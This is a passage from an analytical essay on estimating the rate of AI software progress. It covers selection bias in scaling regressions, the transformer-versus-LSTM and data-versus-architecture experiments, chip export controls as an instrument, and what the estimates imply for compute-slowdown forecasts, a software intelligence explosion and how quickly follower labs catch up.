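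A constant for each lab also can't account for changes in a lab's relative position. Suppose a lab increases its compute faster than its competitors while its software goes from average to excellent. Its constant captures only its average advantage over the period, so the regression attributes part of the later improvement to compute. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of such innovations may be part of the performance their model doesn't explain. A constant for each family would handle this case, because it can differ between a lab's older and newer families.

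A constant for each lab does not remove differences between models that the lab builds at about the same time, and a constant for each model family has the same weakness.

Developer fixed effects can increase the bias from inaccurate compute figures. Suppose the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, so the error in log compute has a variance of (ln 2)² = 0.48. If recorded log compute has a standard deviation of 2.2 across all models of a given date, the errors alone give a δ of −0.48/2.2² = −0.10. If the standard deviation within each lab is only 1, adding the fixed effects changes δ to −0.48. For closed labs, whose compute is mostly guesswork, correcting for a real difference between labs could therefore make the estimate worse.

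## What do training experiments add?

Model families and developer constants reduce the bias from labs' choices, but they still rely on models that labs chose to build. In a training experiment, researchers set the algorithm and the compute. They can train an old design and a new one over the same range of compute, so the better software doesn't systematically get more or less of it. This makes the selection coefficient δ zero by design, which is why Whitfill recommends such experiments.

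The main example is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. It avoids selection bias, but its results show that the advantage of some algorithms grows with compute, which raises a different problem.

### Old and new components at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues studied which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold reduction in training compute that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They replaced individual components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

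Most components had little effect on the compute needed. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05. The reductions also overlapped. Reverting four components together should have raised the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 if their separate effects multiplied, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. Combining the gains that inventors report would therefore exaggerate progress, especially since those gains tend to be larger than the ones measured in later comparisons.

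The switch to transformers was different in that it saved more compute at larger scales. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent design before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, gives an extrapolated advantage of about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. That is reasonably close to the 61-fold saving in translation that Ho and colleagues cite.

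Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and training text also saves more compute at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published scaling law instead of training models to measure it.

They then extended these results along the historical growth of training compute. Combined with estimates from other papers, the results could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold, which is 89% of the total on a log scale. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same total, but a later revision lowers it to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

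The rest of the original total is only 6,930/2,700 = 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 0.09 per year. Tadepalli uses this rate alongside the standard 0.99. It is close to the 0.11 per year from Whitfill's nine-fold calculation only by coincidence, since the 0.09 rate leaves out the transformer.

A model with a fixed budget still gains from the transformer, but less than a frontier model does. Forethought compares the two cases using an earlier version of the paper's figures, which run to 2025. We calculated the annual factors below, which depend on the starting year because the LSTM is the reference design for both 2012 and 2017.

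| Training compute | Total gain over an LSTM by 2025 | Annual factor from 2012 | Annual factor from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 155 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Growing with the frontier | 21,400 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Forethought counts from 2017 and estimates a doubling time of about seven months at the frontier, close to Ho and colleagues' eight. Counting from 2012 gives eleven months, so the agreement depends partly on the starting date. A more informative finding is that progress, measured in logs, is only about half as fast with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations as it is at the frontier.

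### Identical algorithms, different software quality

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how the transformer's advantage grows. With C in operations and an irreducible loss of 1.9, they are

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

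Suppose two labs run the same transformer code, one with 10²² operations and the other with 10²³. Measured against an LSTM, the second lab's software is 2.4 times as good as the first's. Among all labs using this code, log software quality rises by 0.39 for each log unit of compute, so δ is 0.39 even though no lab chose its budget in response to its software.

But if we measure software quality against a transformer instead, the two labs are equal and δ is zero. The rate of progress changes too. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer, which means no progress. Both answers are correct, so a single annual rate for all labs is undefined unless one also states the reference algorithm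 and the amount of compute.

A positive δ lowers the standard estimate in Whitfill's formula. We can use the fitted curves to check whether the estimate is therefore too low. Suppose that every lab uses LSTMs in one year and transformers some years later, while average compute grows from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations and labs' budgets are equally spread out in both years. A regression with a single slope would fit 0.080, the average of the two exponents. The improvement it attributes to the date is the gap between the two curves at 10¹⁸ operations, halfway between the averages on a log scale. That gap is 0.302 in the log of loss above the floor, which corresponds to a compute saving of e^(0.302/0.080), or 44-fold.

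According to the curves, an LSTM would need 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ operations, and about 540 times as much to match one trained with 10²⁰. The regression therefore overstates the gain for small models and understates it for large ones.

Whitfill's formula doesn't strictly apply here because it corrects an estimate towards one true rate, using one true scaling exponent. This example has two exponents, and the saving from software changes with compute. The formula can still describe how the average multiplier grows relative to an LSTM. But part of that growth comes from scaling up, so the formula doesn't measure how much a lab would improve on a fixed budget.

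Scale dependence may itself result from labs' choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods they couldn't yet afford to use. If so, the experiments correctly measure how the resulting algorithms perform at each scale, but not what researchers would have found if compute had stopped growing.

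### Extrapolating from small models

The project had little compute, and its experiments are tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's 2026 survey notes that the training runs stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, or below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Ho calls this extrapolation "heroic" and adds that scale dependence could change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they changed that difference by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold (1.8-fold a year) to 35,860-fold (2.6-fold a year), compared with 3,360-fold in the revised main estimate. When they held the curve's coefficient fixed instead, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. We consider the narrower range more reasonable because the second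 method also changes the losses at scales where the researchers had measured them.

Tuning is another source of error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. An LSTM with badly chosen settings would make the transformer's advantage look too large, and if the settings got worse as models got larger, the advantage would also appear to grow with size. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older training method, was much worse for transformers than its successor Adam, but later work found that the gap was small with the right settings.

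Controlling compute removes selection bias but not every bias that favours newer methods. An experiment also measures what a method can do when the researchers use it, while the historical estimates describe the software that labs used. A method can save a lot of compute in an experiment years before most labs adopt it.

The experiments also left out differences in training data, and the totals don't include post-training. We shouldn't treat the 22,000-fold figure as a target that the experiments have nearly reached, because it comes from the regression that Whitfill criticises and may include gains from better data. If the regression is biased, coming close to its result doesn't show that the experiments have found all the important innovations. Ho sees no clean way to compare the two sets of numbers, because they measure somewhat different things.

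### What did the measured gains consist of?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who describes himself as far from an expert on this topic, uses these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the usual rates of software progress are misleading. He thinks the transformer was a major advance, but that later improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes perhaps a two- to threefold gain to mixture-of-experts designs and guesses that tricks Gundlach and colleagues didn't study added another factor of two.

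Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods made it practical for models to process much longer texts, which is valuable but hard to express as a saving in compute. Better data raised performance on benchmarks and applications. Long reasoning and training from human feedback changed what models could do, and he doesn't think efficiency is a good measure of either.

Engineers also work constantly to keep chips busy. This lowers costs but doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the gains are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of fourfold a year counts some of this work twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. Calling this recovery a 1.5-fold software gain would count it twice, because the growth in the lab's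 compute already includes it.

Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of scale dependence. He imagines that labs switched to transformers in 2018 and then scaled them up until 2025 without changing the algorithm. He says that if the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale, their method would count that growth as additional software progress.

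This is true of a comparison with a fixed LSTM baseline, but the 2024 regression works differently. If its sample contained only transformers, the fitted exponent would absorb the effect, and the regression would find no progress. The problem arises because the regression fits one exponent to designs with different exponents. The estimate then describes some intermediate scale, as the earlier two-year example shows. Byrnes is right that it doesn't describe progress at fixed compute in general, but the experiments don't show that most of the measured rate is an artefact.

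### Crossing model designs with datasets

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed several experiments, including one to find out how much software progress comes from data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a small version of this experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in September 2026.

The experiment used public model designs from between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public datasets from the same years. The researchers trained different combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one dataset wouldn't fairly compare models trained on different text.

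At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. The rate for model designs is close to Byrnes's guess of 30% a year. Going from the oldest design and dataset to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49 to 1.65.

The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because separate, additive effects for model and data explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But multiplying the separate compute savings would overstate the total, as it would for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The product is 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7), while a gain of 1.57-fold a year for six years gives a total of 15-fold.

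A factor of 1.57 is a growth rate of 0.45 per year, about half the 0.96 from Ho and colleagues' coefficients. This experiment avoids selection bias and covers changes in training data, so it is useful evidence that the standard rate is too high for small models trained with public methods. It can't show that the rate is too high at the frontier, because the researchers expect some improvements to matter only at larger scales or with longer texts. They also left out synthetic data, new data from human experts and post-training, and they had to choose one design and one dataset to represent each year. The results also depend on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes legal and scientific text, did worse than an older collection of web pages, perhaps because training on ordinary English prose helps more on these tests.

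Data gains may also shrink with scale. The researchers think careful filtering helps small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Data's contribution to software quality would then fall as compute rises, which would make δ negative among labs with identical methods. The transformer has the opposite effect. Mixture-of-experts designs probably do too, since Forethought cites estimates that their advantage grows with compute and reaches 7- to 20-fold, well above the twofold that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. We therefore can't tell the sign of the overall effect at the frontier from the transformer alone.

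Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledge that few organisations have enough compute to test a method in a frontier training run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much software progress each group makes. This would test whether labs with more compute find better algorithms because they can run more experiments, which is one reason to expect a positive δ. It would not measure how training compute affects a model's capability. The paper suggests some cheaper versions, such as using AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the compute.

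### Finding an instrument

Whitfill's other remedy, an instrumental variable, works with historical records. The instrument must change how much compute labs use (relevance) and be unrelated to their software quality (exclusion). The researcher then uses only the differences in compute that the instrument caused.

In the one-input model, after removing time trends, the estimated scaling exponent is

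β̂ = −Cov(Z, ln L)/Cov(Z, ln C) = β × (1 + Cov(Z, ε)/Cov(Z, ln C))

If the instrument is unrelated to ε, the last fraction is zero and the estimate approaches the true exponent. Otherwise, the fraction has the same effect as δ in the earlier formulas. A weak instrument, which barely changes compute, makes the denominator small, so even a slight relationship with software quality can cause a large error.

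In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how labs' use of compute per researcher responds to the price of labour relative to compute. More productive researchers might earn higher wages and also use more compute, which would distort a simple comparison, so Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the price ratio. With 27 observations, the first-stage F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 125 in one version of the analysis and 9.9 in another. Economists often treat values below 10 as a warning sign.

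Local wages would be a poor instrument for training compute. Places with high wages may attract better researchers, so wages could be related to software quality directly.

### Could chip export controls serve as an instrument?

American controls on chip exports to China look more promising. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022 and, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), strengthened them in October 2023 and December 2024. The controls came from outside the labs and made advanced chips harder for Chinese labs to get. A researcher could compare how compute and capability changed at Chinese and American labs after each round of controls.

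The export controls probably fail the exclusion requirement, because scarce compute gives labs a reason to improve their software. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compute efficiency and cheaper deployment, including model compression and tuning that changes few of a model's parameters. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also increased their copying of open language-model projects much more than American developers did.

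This evidence is suggestive at best, because Jin and colleagues report associations, and much of the research they counted is meant to make finished models cheaper to adapt or run, which may not reduce the compute needed for initial training. But even a small response would matter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the controls cut a lab's compute to a third and led it to improve its software 1.2-fold. The fraction in the formula would be ln 1.2/(−ln 3) = −0.17. If the analysis then gave a threefold annual rate while compute grew fivefold a year, the true rate would be 1.10 − 0.17 × 2.71 = 0.64 per year, or 1.9-fold.

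Hidden compute would push the estimate in the same direction. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. If recorded compute fell more than actual compute, capability would seem to depend less on compute than it does, so the fitted exponent would be too low and software progress would look too fast.

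The controls also affected a whole country at once, so any other change that differed between China and the United States could distort the comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first round of controls, and labs in both countries changed their plans. Chinese labs could also train on the output of the new American models, and this improved the Chinese labs' software for reasons unrelated to chips.

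A better instrument would change compute after a lab had fixed its training method, when it had no time to respond. A hardware failure that ended a training run early would do this, but labs usually lower the learning rate over the planned length of a run, so a run that stops early does worse than one planned to be that length. A researcher would also need many such failures with published compute figures and results, and labs rarely report them. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the range of compute that the failures affected, which matters if the benefit of better software depends on scale.

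## Which forecasts change if the rate is wrong?

Selection bias changes how much progress is attributed to compute and how much to software, but not their combined effect. A forecast that extends both trends therefore hardly changes if the estimated rate of software progress is wrong. A forecast can change a lot if it needs the software rate on its own, for example because it assumes that compute growth slows or that AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

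### When compute or data slow down

In the earlier example with four models, the true exponent was 0.3, software improved at 0.5 per year and data grew at s = 1. The table shows the yearly fall in log loss that the true model and the two biased fits predict if the growth rate of data then changes.

| Future growth of data per year | True model | Fit if the small-data lab is better | Fit if the large-data lab is better |
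|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 1 (as before) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.075 |

If data stop growing, one fit predicts one and a half times the true improvement and the other predicts half of it. In general, if data grow at a new rate s′, the predicted fall is wrong by βδ(s′ − s). The error is zero if the rate stays at s and increases with the size of the slowdown.

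The errors in the exponent and the rate cancel only if the forecaster takes both from the same fit. Suppose the small-data lab is better, and a forecaster combines the estimated rate of 1.0 with the correct exponent of 0.3 from a training experiment. The predicted fall is 0.3 × (1.0 + 1) = 0.60 a year instead of 0.45, even though data keep growing at the same rate.

Forecasts that add a published rate of software progress to a trend in compute can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, labs get there in 3.4 years when software improves threefold a year, and in 4.3 years when it improves at half that logarithmic rate, or about 1.7-fold a year. With constant compute, the same two rates give 8.4 and 16.8 years.

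Ajeya Cotra's well-known "biological anchors" model uses the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, and its median date was originally around 2050. According to Epoch AI's survey, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had assumed too little software progress.

### A forecast that doesn't need the split

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predict how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. They use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assume spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assume computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its previous rate until 2028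 and more slowly afterwards.

With the slowdown, models can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because models reach any given task length later and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

The calculation needs neither the scaling exponent nor the rate of software progress:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

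Horizon growth is k(s + g), where s is the growth of training compute, g is software progress, and k is the effect of an extra log unit of effective compute. The researchers assume that software progress depends on the compute labs use for experiments, so that g = r × (growth of experimental compute). If experimental and training compute grow equally fast, horizon growth is k(1 + r)s. Dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth therefore gives k(1 + r). Selection might make k look too small and r too large, but the forecast uses only k(1 + r), not k or r separately.

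The split between compute and software doesn't affect the forecast if software progress slows in proportion to compute, but it does if software progress continues at its old pace. Take the paper's estimates (k = 0.454 and g = 1.265) and compute growth of 1.35 per year, and suppose compute growth halves. If software slows with it, the doubling time of the horizon rises from 7 months to 14. If software keeps its old pace, the doubling time rises only to 9.4 months, or to 10.6 months if the rate of software progress is half the estimate and the slope is correspondingly steeper. In this example, the assumption about what drives software changes the forecast more than a twofold error in the rate does.

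The researchers also tried a version in which software progress depends on staff as well as compute. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave staff two-thirds of the weight, but the estimate they cite, by Ho and Whitfill, gives two-thirds to compute. If we swap the weights, the reduction is about 47%, so the mix-up makes little difference.

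Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delay much more. When the researchers assumed that the effect of compute shrinks as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The forecast also relies on both compute and time horizons having grown at constant rates since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that time horizons have grown faster since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If compute growth didn't also speed up, the past ratio depends on the years used to calculate it, and a ratio from recent years would give shorter delays.

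The supply of chips shows little sign of stalling so far. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, but it still doubles the computing power sold every nine months.

### The software intelligence explosion

The rate of software progress matters most in the debate about what happens once AI systems can do all AI research. Better software would then provide more or better automated researchers, who could improve the software further. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, so called because it would need no additional hardware.

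Whether the process speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to explain the threshold for speeding up in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). In their model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

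Suppose the next two doublings take six and 18 papers. Two researchers need three months for the first, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress fizzles out because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows. If those doublings instead take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the process well before infinity.

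Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. At r = 1, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the previous one.

To estimate r, researchers compare past software progress with past growth in research effort:

r = g / (growth rate of research effort)

Any proportional error in g therefore causes the same proportional error in r. For example, Ho and Whitfill estimate r for OpenAI by assuming the standard threefold progress per year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. They estimate that OpenAI's compute grows at a rate of 1.3 per year and its staff at 0.85. Weighting these by about two-thirds and one-third gives a growth rate of about 1.15 for research effort, so r = 1.10/1.15 = 0.96, or 0.95 with their exact weights.

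The next table repeats the calculation for half and double that rate. The last column assumes that AI researchers multiply while the chips available for experiments stay fixed, so only the one-third weight on researchers applies.

| Growth rate of software | Annual factor | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | r with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.16 |
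| 1.10 | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 2.20 | 9 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

With the standard rate, r is so close to 1 that even a small bias could move it across 1. If compute grows fivefold a year, a selection coefficient of −0.20 would halve the rate, and one of +0.41 would double it. The last column is less sensitive, since r stays below 1 in every row. With these weights and fixed chips, r would exceed 1 only if software improved more than 30-fold a year.

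An error in g also changes the starting speed. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might shorten software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the current doubling time were a year, the same speed-up would shorten it only to two to four months.

The starting speed matters even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing down.

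### Is threefold too low or too high for this debate?

Eth and Davidson argue that threefold a year is too low. The eight-month doubling time behind it leaves out post-training. They also cite a four-month doubling time for the efficiency of running models, which is probably too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and market forces. They settle on six months for both, or fourfold a year. After counting improvements that make models more capable rather than more efficient, they arrive at a rough range of 1 to 4 for r.

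Raising the estimated rate of software progress from threefold to tenfold a year would roughly double r, because r depends on the growth rate, which rises from 1.10 to 2.30, rather than on the annual factor. Ho, who agrees in Epoch AI's survey that threefold is too low, expects r to rise several-fold. He also suspects that progress has sped up recently. If so, the higher rate shouldn't be compared with research effort from earlier years.

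If an estimate leaves out post-training, that is a good reason to raise it. But adding the missing gains to a biased pre-training rate doesn't remove the bias, so Whitfill's objection still applies. The two corrections could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

Ho's main counter-argument is that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress came from scaling up rather than from research. In existing models of the explosion, all of it comes from researchers and their experiments. If half of the standard growth rate came from scaling up training, r would fall from 0.96 to 0.48 even without selection bias.

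This objection is weaker for progress that comes from better data. Ho allows that AI researchers might cause an explosion just by building better environments for models to practise in. After studying the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year.

Eth and Davidson had already considered whether past progress really came from growing compute. They reply that better software makes experiments cheaper, and that labs can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But they accept that researchers may have found easy improvements each time a new scale of compute became available, and that this would stop if compute stopped growing. They therefore lower their range for r to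 between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both outcomes, but a twofold correction for selection could rule one of them out. Halving the range gives 0.25 to 1, which never exceeds the threshold of 1, and doubling it gives 1 to 4, which never falls below it.

A related argument from economics doesn't depend on r. If researchers and compute complement each other, adding researchers without adding compute helps less and less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula of this kind in which even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

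The true rate matters here too, because the limit is a multiple of today's pace. Thirty times a growth rate of 1.10 is 33 per year, or about 14 orders of magnitude, which is too high to constrain much. If the true rate were nine times slower, the limit would be 3.7 per year, or about 39-fold, much less than the 100,000-fold that Ho considers possible.

### Leading labs and followers

A forecast of when a new capability will first appear depends on the rate at which the leading labs improve. A forecast of how quickly that capability will spread, for example to novices who want help with biological weapons, depends on the rate at which other labs catch up, which can be much higher. A regression across all labs averages over both groups, so its result may not suit either forecast.

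For large competitors, measuring the delay directly is often simpler. For each of five models from the summer of 2026, the table shows how much earlier the frontier had reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | First higher score by any lab | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 5 March | 4.4 |
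| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | 5 March | 4.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 5 August | 155.2 | 5 February | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August | 156.2 | 5 February | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.2 | 5 February | 6.2 |

The delays are imprecise. If DeepSeek's model had scored just 0.2 points lower, its delay would have been eight months. But the delays are similar to the gap Epoch AI reported in cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best openly downloadable model trailed closed ones by six to seven months.

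These delays include the followers' own growth in compute, so they don't apply to a university or small company with fixed compute. Such a group depends entirely on better software, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one.

Selection bias can also mislead forecasts of what happens when labs copy each other's software. In the four-model example, if the small-data lab has better software, the large-data lab's log loss is 0.45 lower than the small-data lab's. Once the large-data lab copies that software, the gap grows to 0.60. A forecaster who assumed the labs had equal software would expect no change, and would underestimate how much an advantage in data or compute matters when good methods spread.

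### What the faster gains of 2026 tell us

AI capabilities have recently improved faster than before. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index measures total improvement, so it doesn't show on its own that software progress has more than doubled. Separating the contribution of software from that of compute requires both the growth of training compute and the gain from each log unit of it. The earlier estimates of that gain were about 3.8 points from three Llama families and 6.5 points in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The next table shows the software progress that each implies for the same total improvement of 14 points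 a year.

| Gain per log unit of compute | If training compute grows fivefold a year | If training compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 points | 1.7-fold a year | 8.6-fold a year |
| 3.8 points | 8-fold a year | 40-fold a year |

The right-hand column is a realistic possibility, since Ho notes in Epoch AI's February 2026 survey that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But labs now publish too little about their compute for us to know which column is closer to the truth.

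For the earlier trend, the same calculation gives results that are hard to believe. With compute growing fivefold a year, 6 points a year would mean that software quality either stayed the same (at 3.8 points per log unit) or halved each year (at 6.5). One possible reason is that compute grew more slowly among the models that set these records than in the wider trend.

Reasoning models make the division even harder. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, labs started training models more heavily by trial and error, having them write out their reasoning, and letting them use more computation while answering. A calculation based on training compute counts the benefit of that extra computation as better software.

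The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and labs have concentrated their training. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.
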